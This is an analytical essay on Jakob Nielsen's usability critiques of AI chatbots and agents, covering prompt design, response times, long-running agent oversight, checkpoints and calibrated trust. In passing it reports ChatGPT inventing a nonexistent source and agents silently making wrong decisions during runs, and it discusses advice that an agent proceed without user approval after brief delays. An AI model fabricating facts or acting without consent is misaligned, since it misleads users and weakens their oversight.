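# Jakob Nielsen's usability critiques of AI products and chatbots

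## 2023: basic design errors and the blank prompt box

Jakob Nielsen is a usability researcher who has argued since 2023 that AI products are powerful but hard for ordinary people to use. Usability is how easily, quickly and accurately people can do what they want with a product. It is one part of user experience (UX), which covers everything a person goes through in using a product. UX is also the name of the profession that studies and designs that experience, and Nielsen has worked in it for 43 years, including at Bell Communications Research and Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he founded the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group with Don Norman, another pioneer of the field. He now runs UX Tigers, where he publishes most of his criticism of AI.

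His best-known work is a list of ten usability heuristics, general rules for judging an interface, which dates from 1994:

1. Visibility of system status: people can see what the product is doing.
2. Match between the system and the real world: it uses words and ideas that people already know.
3. User control and freedom: people can undo a step or leave.
4. Consistency and standards: the same thing works the same way everywhere.
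5. Error prevention: the design makes mistakes hard to commit.
6. Recognition rather than recall: the options are in view, so nobody has to remember them.
7. Flexibility and efficiency of use: experts get shortcuts that beginners can ignore.
8. Aesthetic and minimalist design: nothing irrelevant competes for attention.
9. Help with errors: messages explain what went wrong and how to recover.
10. Help and documentation: instructions are at hand when people need them.

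The list is used in heuristic evaluation, in which an expert goes through an interface and notes each place where it breaks a rule. The method is cheap because it needs no test users. Nielsen thinks the rules still hold for AI, with some changes of meaning. In the August 3 *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) wrote that design guidelines had held steady for 30 years and were now shifting. For example, visibility of system status used to mean showing progress through steps that the user chose. With an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input, it means showing how the agent has interpreted the user's goal and what it will do next.

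### Three ways of instructing a computer

In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, published in May 2023, Nielsen (2023) divided the history of the user interface into three paradigms, a division that frames his later writing on AI. In the first, batch processing, which began about 1945, the user submitted a complete set of instructions, often on punched cards, and collected a printout the next morning. A small error could leave the printout blank or meaningless. In the second, command-based interaction, which began around 1964, the user gives one command, sees the result, and decides on the next. Nielsen includes both typed command lines and today's graphical interfaces of windows, icons and menus in this second paradigm.

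He named the third paradigm intent-based outcome specification, in which the user tells the computer what result they want and leaves the steps to it. His example was a request for a pulp science-fiction cover with a space-suited cowboy, set on a planet that had two red moons and no air. Bing Image Creator returned four pictures in seconds, while the same task in Photoshop in 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands. But Nielsen disliked the space suits, and the tools at the time gave him little help in changing them. Users who don't know how a system produced a result can find it hard to correct.

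The second group is debatable, because people have to remember commands on a command line but can pick them from a menu, and that difference matters a great deal to beginners. Most of Nielsen's case against chatbots also rests on this difference, since they combine the newest paradigm with an input field that resembles the oldest kind of command interface. He has since described the chat box as "a command-line terminal disguised as a chat window".

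### Two faults in Midjourney

In September, Nielsen (2023) tried his inspection method on AI in *Classic Usability Important for AI*. He took both of his main examples from Midjourney, an image generator he liked and used every day. The first breaks the consistency rule. Users could tune an image by adding parameters to the prompt, but each parameter had its own scale. Quality ran from 0.25 to 1, while the other four started at zero and went up to 2 for image weight, 100 for chaos, 1,000 for stylize and 3,000 for weird.

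The five settings have different ranges, so knowing that 100 is the maximum for "chaos" doesn't help a user judge how strong a "weird" value of 100 is. Nielsen took this as a sign that each programmer had picked a range alone, and he proposed a single range for all five.

The second fault was the layout of Midjourney's buttons. Midjourney answered each prompt with four thumbnails in a square and placed the buttons for enlarging or varying them below, in a row numbered 1 to 4. To enlarge the bottom-left picture, the user had to work out that it was number 3. Norman had described the same mistake in 1988, with the example of a kitchen stove whose burners form a square while the knobs sit in a line. Arranging the buttons in a square that matches the pictures would fix the problem.

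Both faults were real and easy to fix. Even after daily practice, Nielsen still counted his way through the thumbnails every other time, which is further evidence of the second fault. His article, however, opens by claiming that AI products in general are a "wilderness of egregious usability transgressions". Two faults in one product, chosen by an inspector who was looking for faults, show that a leading AI company had missed some elementary design rules, but not how common such faults were elsewhere. Nielsen also didn't time anyone or count wrong clicks, so we can only guess how much the faults hurt users.

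Nielsen gives better evidence later in the same article, where he compares Midjourney with a competitor, Leonardo.AI. He had used three tools to generate 238 illustrations of two fighting robots, and then needed to find the good ones again. Leonardo.AI showed him 27 designs at a time. Midjourney showed 5, and scrolling through his 76 versions there took 16 screenfuls on a large monitor. Since Leonardo.AI did better with similar technology, the problem was Midjourney's layout and not a limitation of image generation. AI did create the need to sort so many images, since few people who paid a human illustrator ever had 238 drafts.

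Nielsen anticipated the objection that the design couldn't be so bad if millions of people used these products. He answered that these users were early adopters, who put up with half-finished technology, and that the mainstream would abandon anything too difficult. He also argued that people will endure a lot of pain for a large enough gain, such as a free illustration in 20 seconds.

The first answer has not held up well. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, too many to be only early adopters. Much of that use is light, though. Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, cites Gallup's 2026 figures for Gen Z, in which 31% used AI only monthly or every few months and 19% never did, much as in 2025. Few people pay, either. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports from card data on 174 million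 consumers that the biggest providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year. Lisa suggests that subscribers leave because they regard the chatbots as interchangeable, which differs from the abandonment over bad design that Nielsen predicted.

His second answer holds up, but it makes adoption figures weak evidence about design. If people tolerate bad design for a big benefit, heavy use can't prove that a design is good, and a well-designed product may get little use because its benefit is small. The argument needs evidence about what people manage to do with the products.

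### The articulation barrier

Nielsen (2023) made his most ambitious claim of the year in *The Articulation Barrier*, where he tried to estimate how many people have difficulty putting what they want into written words that an AI can act on. He argued in three steps that they make up a large part of the population.

He began with literacy data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which tested nearly a quarter of a million people aged 16 to 65 between 2012 and 2017. At level 1 of its scale, a reader can find the phone number in a job ad but can't draw inferences from the text. Readers at level 2 can make simple inferences, but only those at level 3 or above can construct meaning across longer stretches of text. Nielsen classed everyone below level 3 as low-literacy. That was about half of adults in most rich countries, but a quarter in Japan and more than 85% in Chile, Mexico and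 Türkiye.

Nielsen had found no large international studies of writing skill, but composing a description is generally harder than understanding one, so he suspected that even more people write poorly than read poorly. Because chatbots take instructions as prose, he argued, people who write poorly will struggle to use them. As evidence he pointed to the new job of "prompt engineer", which would hardly exist if everyone could write good prompts, and to the many company departments that have described the software they need in writing and received something useless. He estimated that half the population, "for sure", could not write well enough to use ChatGPT well, and that fewer than 20% of people in places like the United States, Northern Europe and East Asia could make advanced use of it. His best guess for advanced use was 10%.

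The reading scores are solid, but Nielsen's "half" depends on the cutoff for low literacy. The OECD usually counts only level 1 and below as low proficiency. In the second round of its survey, published in December 2024, about a quarter of adults across its member countries scored that low, so this stricter definition would cut Nielsen's figure by about half. The same round showed that adult literacy had improved significantly over roughly a decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, so the scores he relied on are still current.

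Nielsen's second step gives a plausible ordering but no measurement. Reading scores don't show what share of people write too poorly for a given task, and he admitted that the low-articulation user was a "new and unstudied concept".

The third step is the weakest. A department sends off its specification once and waits months for the software, whereas a chatbot replies in seconds and the user can correct it and try again. Today's chatbots can handle misspelled fragments, and they accept speech, so users don't have to write at all. Some clumsy prompting may also come from inexperience. In 2023, Nielsen Norman Group ran a two-week diary study with 18 participants. One key observation, according to a summary by Willison, a software developer and blogger, was that prompts of only a few keywords often come from newcomers. These people are typing as if into a search engine and may write perfectly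 well.

Nielsen's point about specifications holds up, and it has little to do with literacy. The department head in his example reads and writes for a living and still can't state what the software should do. *Intent by Discovery*, from March 2026, repeats the claim about half the population without new data, but it also gives broader reasons for the barrier. Some goals, such as the shape of an object, are hard to put into words at any reading level. A usable request has to contain the desired outcome, the constraints, and the limits of what the AI may do, so "plan my Chicago trip" fails without a budget, the fixed meetings, and a decision on whether the AI may buy tickets. People who must restate their preferences in every session will also leave some out. This version of the argument is stronger because it applies to everybody, but it no longer supports a figure of one half.

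Nobody seems to have tested chatbot users' literacy and then watched them prompt. The closest study, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), followed the real conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The most active users wrote more complex messages, took on more complex and professional tasks, and appeared to complete more of them. Little of this difference seems to have come from practice, since it was present early on and individuals changed little. The complexity of a person's messages rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%, while the gaps between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

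That loosely fits Nielsen's view that the public is divided by a skill people don't gain through use alone, but heavy users may just have jobs that suit a chatbot. The completion figures come from an AI classifier, and the human annotators who checked its labels agreed poorly even with each other. In many of the conversations the classifier marked incomplete, the user had no concrete task, so Hicke and Tomlinson treat the measure as a sign of how concrete a request was, which is arguably closer than completion to what Nielsen means by articulation. Nielsen had also warned that late adopters would be the hardest to serve, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who joined Copilot later in the period tended to behave more like the heavy users.

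The same study is a reason to read more optimistic reports with caution. PYMNTS's *Better AI Prompts Turn Consumer Experiments Into Habits* (2026) describes consumers as increasingly capable users of AI, and PYMNTS's *Why AI’s Most Experienced Users Ask Agents Different Questions* (2026) describes experienced users who rely on it for a wider range of everyday activities, including their finances. Both descriptions may be true of the groups, but if the people who stay with AI were different from the start, comparing them with beginners will overstate how much people learn from experience.

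### Recall, recognition and the empty box

Even people who write well have to know what to ask for. The sixth heuristic applies here because recognizing something is easier than recalling it, which is why menus made computers usable by people who would never learn commands. An empty prompt box shows no options, so users must guess what the product can do. If they guess too low, they get no sign of it, because the product just does what they asked. *User interaction design drives outcomes* (Seth's Blog, 2025) makes the point with two comparisons: people prefer multiple-choice tests to essays, and in a restaurant without a menu they order something simple or regret what they might have had. In the *UX Roundup* for August 24, Nielsen (2026) called the effect "blank-canvas paralysis" in creation tools and advised designers to show a sample or a template instead of an empty canvas.

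The missing quality is discoverability, or how easily users find out what a product can do. Surveys suggest that AI has little of it. MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026) reports a National Research Group survey which found that most AI users don't know its potential beyond basic search. Nielsen Norman Group has published an article about the chatbots that companies add to their websites, titled *What Is Your Site's AI Chatbot for? Users Can't Tell*.

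On October 9, 2026, Nielsen reported that users quickly settle on a narrow set of AI prompts. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno had published supporting evidence earlier that year in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which examined about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 people in 2023 and 2024. They separated people's tasks from their wording, and found that users settled on a few ways of asking within a handful of sessions and reused them for a much more varied set of tasks. Phrases from users' first sessions came back 5 to 50 times more often than others. Zhu and colleagues call this an "agency paradox", because an interface that permits any input seems to produce less exploration. People who varied their wording early also kept using the chatbot longer, although the logs can't establish causation. The data came from a free research site, which Hicke and Tomlinson compared with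 Copilot and found to attract unusually skilled users. They also saw individuals move from exploring toward repeating what had worked.

In the May 11 *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) noted that people take on a broader range of tasks with AI than with traditional search. They still do far less with AI products than the products allow.

### Nielsen's remedies

In May 2023 Nielsen wrote that he didn't know the solution, but he speculated that it would be a hybrid interface, in which people state what they want but also have buttons and menus that show them what is possible. He pointed, without much enthusiasm, to the writing assistant Grammarly, which had added buttons for a few common requests next to its prompt field. He also doubted that chatbots in their 2023 form would still be typical in a few years.

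By 2026 Nielsen's proposals were more detailed. For the short term, he recommends two kinds of interface aid: prompt augmentation, which helps users build a request without writing it all themselves, and aided prompt understanding, which helps them refine a request by making sense of how prompts work. The standard example of augmentation is a style gallery, which helps because few people can describe an illustration style in words but most can point to one they like. He regards these aids as "training wheels on a text box" because they still assume that users know what they want and lack only the vocabulary.

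For the longer term he proposes "intent by discovery", in which people find out what they want by reacting to alternatives. He sketches six forms of it:

| Form | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Spatial navigation | Moves a cursor across a map of generated versions, or repeatedly picks the better of two |
| Direct manipulation | Enlarges a picture or moves a wall in the result, and the AI adapts the rest |
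| Socratic scaffolding | Answers questions, such as whether a product launch should aim for quick revenue or long-term awareness |
| Generative interface | Works with sliders or boards that the AI creates for one task and then removes |
| Curation | Throws together examples, such as a rival's report, a color palette and a voice memo |
| Subtractive sculpting | Deletes the unwanted parts of an overfull first version |

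Nielsen reports no tests of these predictions, but there is some evidence for the simpler hybrid idea. The slide deck *AI Interface Design* quotes a March 2026 assessment by Moran of Nielsen Norman Group, who found it "error-prone and cognitively taxing" to read a chatbot's options and type one back, and "substantially faster and easier" to click an answer in a question panel in Anthropic's Claude. This supports using buttons when the AI already has specific options to offer, but it is little evidence for a map of a thousand possible designs.

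The six forms also suit some people and materials better than others. People can choose between two pictures at a glance, but choosing between two contracts takes careful reading, as does cutting down what Nielsen calls a "hyper-detailed document". When the product is text, the half of the population whose literacy he worries about would benefit least from subtractive sculpting. Having the AI ask them questions, aloud if necessary, looks more promising, and chatbots can already do this.

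### Agents and discoverability

On November 23, 2026, Nielsen returned to discoverability, writing that AI agents remove the need for humans to operate individual features. If an agent can work the software, users don't have to hunt for the right menu. *The end of feature discovery as we know it* (Verna, 2026) makes the same argument from the perspective of the companies that build the features. Verna writes that they have spent decades inventing ways to draw attention to new features that almost nobody uses, and that AI could make this effort largely unnecessary.

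This is right for people who know what software can do but can't find the command. Someone who wants a table sorted by date, for example, now only needs to ask. Agents do much less for people who don't suspect that a thing is possible, and those are the people in the surveys and logs above. Agents also give users new things to learn, such as which accounts the agent can reach and what it may do there without asking. Nielsen (2025) had conceded part of this in the August 25 *UX Roundup*, where he forecast the end of user interfaces for websites and applications but said the agent itself would still have one.

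The agents' interfaces are not simple so far. In *Interfaces in the Age of AI*, Birman, an interface designer, lists what ChatGPT now shows its users (Chat, Work, Codex, sidebars, libraries, modes, "a pile of switches") and admits he has no idea what it all is. He adds that someone still has to decide which actions a product offers to an agent, what to call them and what information they need, and can only do this well by understanding the people the agent works for. Microsoft has faced the older form of the problem with Copilot, its assistant in the Office programs. According to Microsoft Design, the company's researchers tried entry points in the ribbon, in search and at the top of the document, and had to weigh making Copilot easy to find against tiring users with one more decision.

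So with agents, users no longer have to search for features, but they still have to work out what they can ask for. Nielsen suggests that a system could look at the user's calendar, open documents and past routines, then draft likely requests for the user to confirm. Users would then only have to recognize a useful request, not recall one. Suggestions drawn from a calendar or an open document might show people something new, but those based on past routines will mostly repeat what users already do.

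## 2023 to 2026: from demanding faster AI to designing for long waits

In *The Need for Speed in AI*, Nielsen (2023) compared the AI tools of the time to a snail and told their makers to speed them up. Two years later, some AI tasks ran for hours, and he turned to how people can stay in control during such long waits.

### The three response-time limits

Nielsen judged speed by three limits that he had published in his 1993 book *Usability Engineering* and based roughly on Robert Miller's 1968 recommendations.

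| Limit | What users experience | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The result seems instantaneous, as if they had caused it themselves | They can feel that they are handling objects on the screen directly |
| 1 second | They notice the delay but keep their train of thought | They go on exploring and trying alternatives |
| 10 seconds | They dislike the wait but can keep their attention on the goal | Short-term memory still holds their place in the task |

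After waiting 10 seconds, people start thinking about other things and have to reorient themselves when the computer responds. This happened to Nielsen while he was adjusting the settings of the image generator Leonardo.AI to get a picture of a happy but serious computer user. Each run took about 90 seconds, so he lost track of what he was doing with the settings between runs.

For chatbots, he cited average response times that Bret Kinsella of Voicebot.AI had published for late June 2023. Google's Search Generative Experience took 4.4 seconds, ChatGPT 3.5 took 6.1, Perplexity 7.4, Bing Chat 13.0 and ChatGPT 4.0 41.3. All five exceeded the 1-second limit, and Bing Chat and ChatGPT 4.0 also exceeded the 10-second limit. These figures are now out of date, and they were changing fast even then. Bing Chat had taken 25.6 seconds earlier that month.

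When a company couldn't make its tool faster, Nielsen recommended remedies from older software. The tool should show a simple sign that the computer is working during a wait of 2 to 10 seconds, and a progress bar or percentage during a longer one. It could also show the first of four images before the rest are ready, or let users type their next prompt while they wait.

Nielsen argued that the limits had lasted 55 years because they follow from the speed of signals in the human body and the way the brain evolved to cope with it. This explanation fits the shortest limit best. Nerve signals take a fraction of a second, so their speed can't explain why attention should drift after 10 seconds rather than 5 or 20. Habit also matters, since people used to fast web searches notice delays of little more than a second. Even so, in August 2026 Nielsen was still telling designers to show a progress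 indicator for any wait longer than 10 seconds.

In an experiment presented in April 2026, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested different chatbot delays (*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*). 240 people in the United States each used OpenAI's GPT-4o for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The software delayed the start of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same delay throughout.

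If 10 seconds were an important threshold, people who waited 20 seconds should have behaved differently. But Tan and colleagues found no significant effect of delay on how many prompts people sent, how much they copied, or how much effort and frustration they reported. On a seven-point scale, people even rated slower answers as more thoughtful, at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, while the 20-second group's rating didn't differ significantly from either.

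The same model wrote all the answers, so the delay probably improved only people's impression of them. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. This is a poor reason to slow a chatbot down, because users would be crediting it with extra thinking it hadn't done. The participants were also paid to finish, whereas a customer can give up and leave. Nobody measured whether their attention wandered, which is the concern behind the 10-second limit. Still, the experiment is evidence against Nielsen's broader assumption that people always want a faster answer.

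### When the wait lasts hours

In *Slow AI*, Nielsen (2025) described waits too long for a progress bar to make them pleasant. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches sources and writes a report, often took half an hour. A 15-second clip from the video generator Sora 2 often took 10 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly worked on some tasks for up to 30 hours. Nielsen saw this as a return to the batch processing of the punched-card era. But punched-card jobs followed explicit instructions, while an agent makes many decisions of its own, so a user who comes back the next morning may find that it worked on the wrong thing all night.

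Waits of this length are now ordinary for some people. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily. Their typical runs lasted from 5 minutes to more than 19 hours, and they then needed between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of the output. For one of them, whose runs took 5 to 30 minutes, understanding the results took longer than producing them. Nielsen calls this delay "cognitive latency" in *Think-Time UX*, a follow-up to *Slow AI*. It is the time between getting information from a computer and being able to do something useful with it, and faster machines won't shorten it.

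His forecast of far longer waits is less convincing. In October 2025 he wrote that the best models could mostly manage two-hour tasks and that this length doubled every seven months, so that in 9 years AI would handle tasks that take 7 years. But these figures measure how long the tasks take skilled humans, not AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publicized the trend by estimating the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. An AI might finish a week of human work in an hour, so longer tasks needn't mean equally long waits.

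The arithmetic again confuses the time a machine runs with the time a person would need. Nine years contain about 15 doublings, and two hours doubled 15 times is about 65,500 hours. That is 7.5 years for a machine running day and night, but a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need almost 33 years. On Nielsen's own trend, AI would therefore become capable of a seven-year human project after about seven and a half years. The two-hour starting point is also out of date, and nobody knows whether the doubling time will stay constant for that long. His design advice doesn't depend on the forecast, though, since a wait of one night already causes the problems he describes.

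### Before the run: questions and a contract

Nielsen's first recommendation is that a slow AI should ask clarifying questions before it starts, because a wrong assumption can waste hours. Deep Research does this, and he says it has saved him many times. An AI making a feature film could show a storyboard first. Misunderstandings are common enough to justify these checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a benchmark called Collaborative Gym, in which communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with a real user.

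The run contract comes next. This summary states the expected time as a range, the cost cap, what counts as done, and what the AI will not do. In Nielsen's example, a marketing team wants the AI to draft and score 1,500 variants of newsletter content in five languages. The contract estimates six to ten hours and caps the cost at $220. The AI may not email the drafts to customers and may use only the style guides in one named folder. The team can accept these terms or change them, for example by cutting the job to 600 variants, lowering the cap to $150 and asking to approve a set of samples midway.

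A good contract would also update its estimates after such a change. If time and cost are proportional to the number of variants, 600 variants should take about 2.4 to 4 hours and cost at most $88. The team's new cap allows 25 cents per variant, up from about 15, even though it looks stricter.

Nielsen then weakens his own contract by saying that if it takes more than a second to appear, the AI should assume the user has looked away and start without approval, except for actions that can't be undone. He accepts some wasted computing in exchange for finishing sooner. But he had defended clarifying questions by arguing that wrong assumptions waste hours of people's time and millions of tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure use. A cost cap also does little good if the spending starts before anyone has agreed to it.

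His advice for absent users raises the same difficulty. When the AI needs a decision during a run, he wants it to wait for a limited time, such as four hours on a business day, and then ask a named colleague or choose the option with the least risk and cost. It should record the choice and let the user return to that point with one click. This is sensible for small matters such as a file format, which shouldn't stall a run all weekend, but risky when the choice determines what the result means.

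The researchers interviewed by Suh and colleagues had run into such choices. One discovered by accident that an experiment used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another checked that the agent had followed the agreed plan, but later found a mistake in how it had done so. All 12 struggled to reconstruct what their agents had decided and why. Even a contract the user has read and accepted leaves many such decisions open.

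One way to reconcile Nielsen's two pieces of advice is to let the AI start immediately on work that any answer would require, such as reading the style guides, and delay the expensive part. Another is to run a trial first. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people brief humans and AI on long projects, proposes that an AI produce rough drafts to settle what the user wants and then do a complete test run. The marketing team would probably learn more from ten finished newsletter variants than from the contract.

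### During the run: progress and interruptions

Once the run is under way, people want to know how far it has come, but counting finished steps can mislead them. Nielsen gives the example of a plan with 80 trivial steps and 20 heavy ones. If a trivial step takes one minute and a heavy one takes 20, the whole run takes 480 minutes. When the trivial steps are done, 80% of the steps are finished but only about 17% of the time has passed.

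He therefore wants progress estimates weighted by time, and a display that shows which step is holding up the rest and when the current step will end. The forecast should start wide and narrow as the run goes on, for example from "four to twelve hours" to 6.3–7.1 hours, with a note that 78% of similar runs finished within that range. If the job is stuck in a queue, users should see their position and the reason. Nielsen added in *Progress Indicators Ease the Wait* (August 2026) that progress indicators now have to serve people who have walked away.

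Nielsen proposes "conceptual breadcrumbs", short summaries of what the AI has concluded so far, because users can't judge the quality of the work from a progress percentage, even an accurate one. An expert who reads that the AI has found three main arguments against the starting hypothesis can assess that finding and may see a reason to step in, whereas "Downloaded paper 245" shows only that the AI is busy.

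Since few people will sit and watch, Nielsen sorts notifications into three tiers:

- If the AI can't continue without the user, it sends a push notification at once, an email after 30 minutes and a text message after two hours.
- If it can continue but advice would improve the result, it shows a message when the user next opens the program and sends a low-priority email after four hours.
- If the task is finished, it follows the user's preference, which may be an immediate message or a daily digest.

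The first tier works only if it stays rare. On October 23, 2026, Nielsen warned that false alarms teach users to ignore real ones.

On November 9 Nielsen discussed what people should do while they wait for agents. In *Think-Time UX* he had already argued that anything longer than a few seconds should run in the background by default, so that people can get on with other work. It can be hard to focus on other work during the wait, though. In a preliminary study for *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 18 people who used AI tools turned to other tasks while the AI worked, but several kept switching back to check on it. One did so constantly for fear of losing "my flow". In an October 2026 article on flow, the state of total absorption in a task, Nielsen named latency and interruption as the two main threats to it. People who switch to other work while a slow agent runs avoid the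 latency but expose themselves to interruption.

Chang and colleagues then built Sidekick, a display to reduce the checking. It works alongside a computer-use agent, which clicks and types in ordinary programs. A small window shows the agent's screen and a one-sentence summary. The window's color changes from green through yellow and orange to red as failed actions accumulate, and at red, Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns, Sidekick replays what the agent did, with spoken commentary. Nielsen had suggested a similar traffic light in *Slow AI*.

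In a test of Sidekick, 30 people did arithmetic for eight minutes at a time while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to make two errors in every column of 16 entries. With an ordinary chat window, an average of 2.51 errors per session remained in the spreadsheet, compared with 1.31 with Sidekick, a drop of 48%. A corner window with written summaries and an unchanging color left 2.32, which was not significantly better than chat. One participant said the unchanging color made it seem that everything was fine.

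In the August 3 roundup, Nielsen reported this as half the errors "at no attention cost". The drop in errors is well supported, and people's arithmetic didn't suffer, but his other claims go further than the data. He called the number of task switches "statistically identical", but failing to find a significant difference (p = .080) isn't evidence that there was none. He also listed total scores of 162 points for Sidekick and 148 for chat without mentioning that this difference wasn't significant either (p = .079).

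On the spreadsheet alone, Sidekick's lead of about 20 points was significant, but its size depends on the scoring. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, a difference of 15 points per entry. Sidekick's 1.2 fewer errors therefore account for about 18 of the 20 points.

Nielsen drew four guidelines from the study: show status through color, signal changes with sound, let people review the agent's history visually, and interrupt them only for decisions. These are plausible, but Chang and colleagues tested the features together. Twenty-one participants praised the color, yet the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two isolated wrong entries might not have changed it. The replay may account for much of the benefit. An eight-minute session, with a penalty tuned to make people watch for errors, is also very different from an overnight run.

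### Stopping a run and keeping the good parts

Monitoring is useful only if people can act on what they see. On October 19, 2026, Nielsen wrote that users must be able to halt an AI run. *Slow AI* gives an example from his own work. He had asked ChatGPT for ten thumbnail ideas for a video, a job that could take half an hour. Partway through, he saw that the AI was basing its pictures on a figure of speech in the script and kept drawing a needle and thread. He stopped it and told it to avoid the idea. He could do this only because the pictures arrived one by one.

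Stopping a job loses little work if the system has saved its progress. Nielsen wants long jobs divided into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, with a permanent record of each action and regular checkpoints, or saved states from which a job can resume. A job that crashes at step 1,276 can then continue from there. Each step also has to be safe to repeat, so that a restart doesn't do things like send the same email twice. Users could also return to a checkpoint if the AI made a mistake after it.

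Partial results give people a reason to stop early. A video tool can show a rough cut before the final version, and a research tool can report preliminary findings labeled "based on 40% of sources analyzed". In one of Nielsen's examples, a nine-hour study of competitors has covered the most important quarter of them by the third hour. A product manager with an upcoming board meeting can use those findings, stop the study, and schedule the rest for the weekend.

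Users find it hardest to stop runs that have already taken a long time. Nielsen blames the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. He recommends showing users what they can keep. Suppose an AI has spent 15 hours collecting sound data and 5 hours analyzing it badly. If "cancel" deletes everything, a second attempt takes another 20 hours, and many people will settle for the bad analysis. If they can keep the data, the AI only has to redo the 5 hours of analysis. (Nielsen puts the reusable share at 80% and the remaining work at 4 hours, but 15 hours out of 20 is 75%.) The first 20 hours have passed whatever users choose, so they only have to decide whether a sound analysis is worth waiting 5 more.

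Salvaging work from a failed run works when the fault lies in the last stage. If the AI misunderstood the question at the start, it may have collected the wrong data, leaving little to salvage. Somebody also has to notice the problem. A breadcrumb one hour into the analysis could have limited the loss to that hour, so salvaging work partly substitutes for better reporting earlier in the run.

### Coming back to a finished run

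After a day of other work, Nielsen sometimes struggled to remember what he had wanted from a Deep Research report. He therefore asks for a summary that shows returning users their original request, the main decisions so far, and the time and money spent. If the task is still running, the summary should also include what will happen if the user does nothing. For a finished task, a short reminder of the request and the approach may be enough. In April 2026, Nielsen wrote that AI summaries rescue users from "context decay".

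Suh and colleagues think a summary solves only part of the problem. A reader can ask about what the summary mentions, but may not suspect that the agent dropped a promising idea. Their system, Atlas, draws the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons for ruling any out. Each result links back to the decisions behind it.

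In the study, 14 researchers reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat and the agent's files. Both versions included the full transcript. With Atlas, they reported a better understanding of the agent's decisions and results, and a much lower workload.

This is probably the study behind the November 6 roundup, in which Nielsen reported that "decision maps" beat transcripts for overseeing long-running agents. If so, that finding is based on what people said about their own understanding. In the Sidekick experiment, people made fewer errors than with plain chat but reported no less workload, and Nielsen concluded that one should trust the hard data over users' impressions. By that standard, the case for decision maps needs a test of whether they help people find more of an agent's bad decisions.

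There is some harder evidence for visual displays of agent runs in general. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentGUI* that people using their display found key elements in the records of agents' work 38% faster. Reviewers have to find these elements before the more difficult task of judging whether the agent made the right choice.

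## 2026: hallucinations, trust and the work of checking AI

Someone who returns to a finished run still has to decide whether to believe the result. Hallucinations, false or invented content that an AI presents as fact, make this hard because they are as well written as everything else. Nielsen and Moran warned UX professionals about hallucinations in *Getting Started with AI for UX*, written when GPT-4 was ChatGPT's newest version. They advised starting with small tasks, such as drafting interface text, and asking for sources. The sources needed checking too, since ChatGPT had once cited a Nielsen Norman Group employee who didn't exist.

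They wrote that hallucinations would do no damage as long as a person checked the output, but that person had to know the subject. They thought experienced designers could probably tell sound advice from invented advice, while junior staff should avoid AI design critiques altogether. This kind of review was workable with a tool that returned a few paragraphs at a time.

### From operator to supervisor

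By March 2026, when Nielsen published *Intent by Discovery*, agents were doing much longer jobs. People who carry out each step themselves can catch a mistake as they make it, but an agent works mostly out of sight. Nielsen compares the change to going from driving a car to managing a chauffeur. Producing the work now takes little effort, so judging it becomes the bottleneck.

In 1986, Norman described two gaps between people and computers. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of getting a computer to do what you want, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of knowing whether what it did was right. According to *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), research on prompting has focused on execution and far less on evaluation, even though generative AI returns larger results that are harder to inspect. Nielsen made a similar shift. His articulation barrier of 2023 was a problem of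 execution, and by 2026 he was writing about evaluation.

He wants new measures of usability to match. These four matter most for checking:

| Older measure | Nielsen's new measure | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Error prevention | Clarification quality | Does the AI ask the right question at the right time? |
| Efficiency of execution | Verification efficiency | How quickly and accurately can people tell whether the result meets their goal? |
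| Time on task | Time to correct | How long does it take to put a wrong result right? |
| Satisfaction | Calibrated trust | Do people rely on the AI as much as its actual reliability warrants? |

Nielsen calls trust the primary measure but doesn't explain how to score it, and a single score would mislead. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right. A user who accepts all of them makes 90 correct decisions. A more careful user who rejects 8 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 10 of the right ones, makes 88. To show the difference between these users, a test has to count accepted errors and rejected correct answers separately, then weigh them by how much harm each does. Time to correct is also incomplete as a measure, because users can't start correcting an error until they notice it.

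### Three layers and a $500 transfer

Nielsen divides an agent's interface into three layers. In the first, the user states the goal in text, speech or pictures. The second shows the agent's plan, the sources of its data and the other people it will affect, and prompts the user for consent before any high-stakes step. The third is the familiar screen of buttons and sliders, which people use only for small corrections and emergencies.

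Nielsen's example is an AI that proposes moving $500. If a user asked it to pay a roofer's invoice, for instance, the AI would show the account, recipient and amount, with a link to the invoice, and the user could correct the amount by hand. Nielsen wants people to authorize items one by one, with the sources highlighted and perhaps a three-second countdown, instead of clicking an "Approve All" button.

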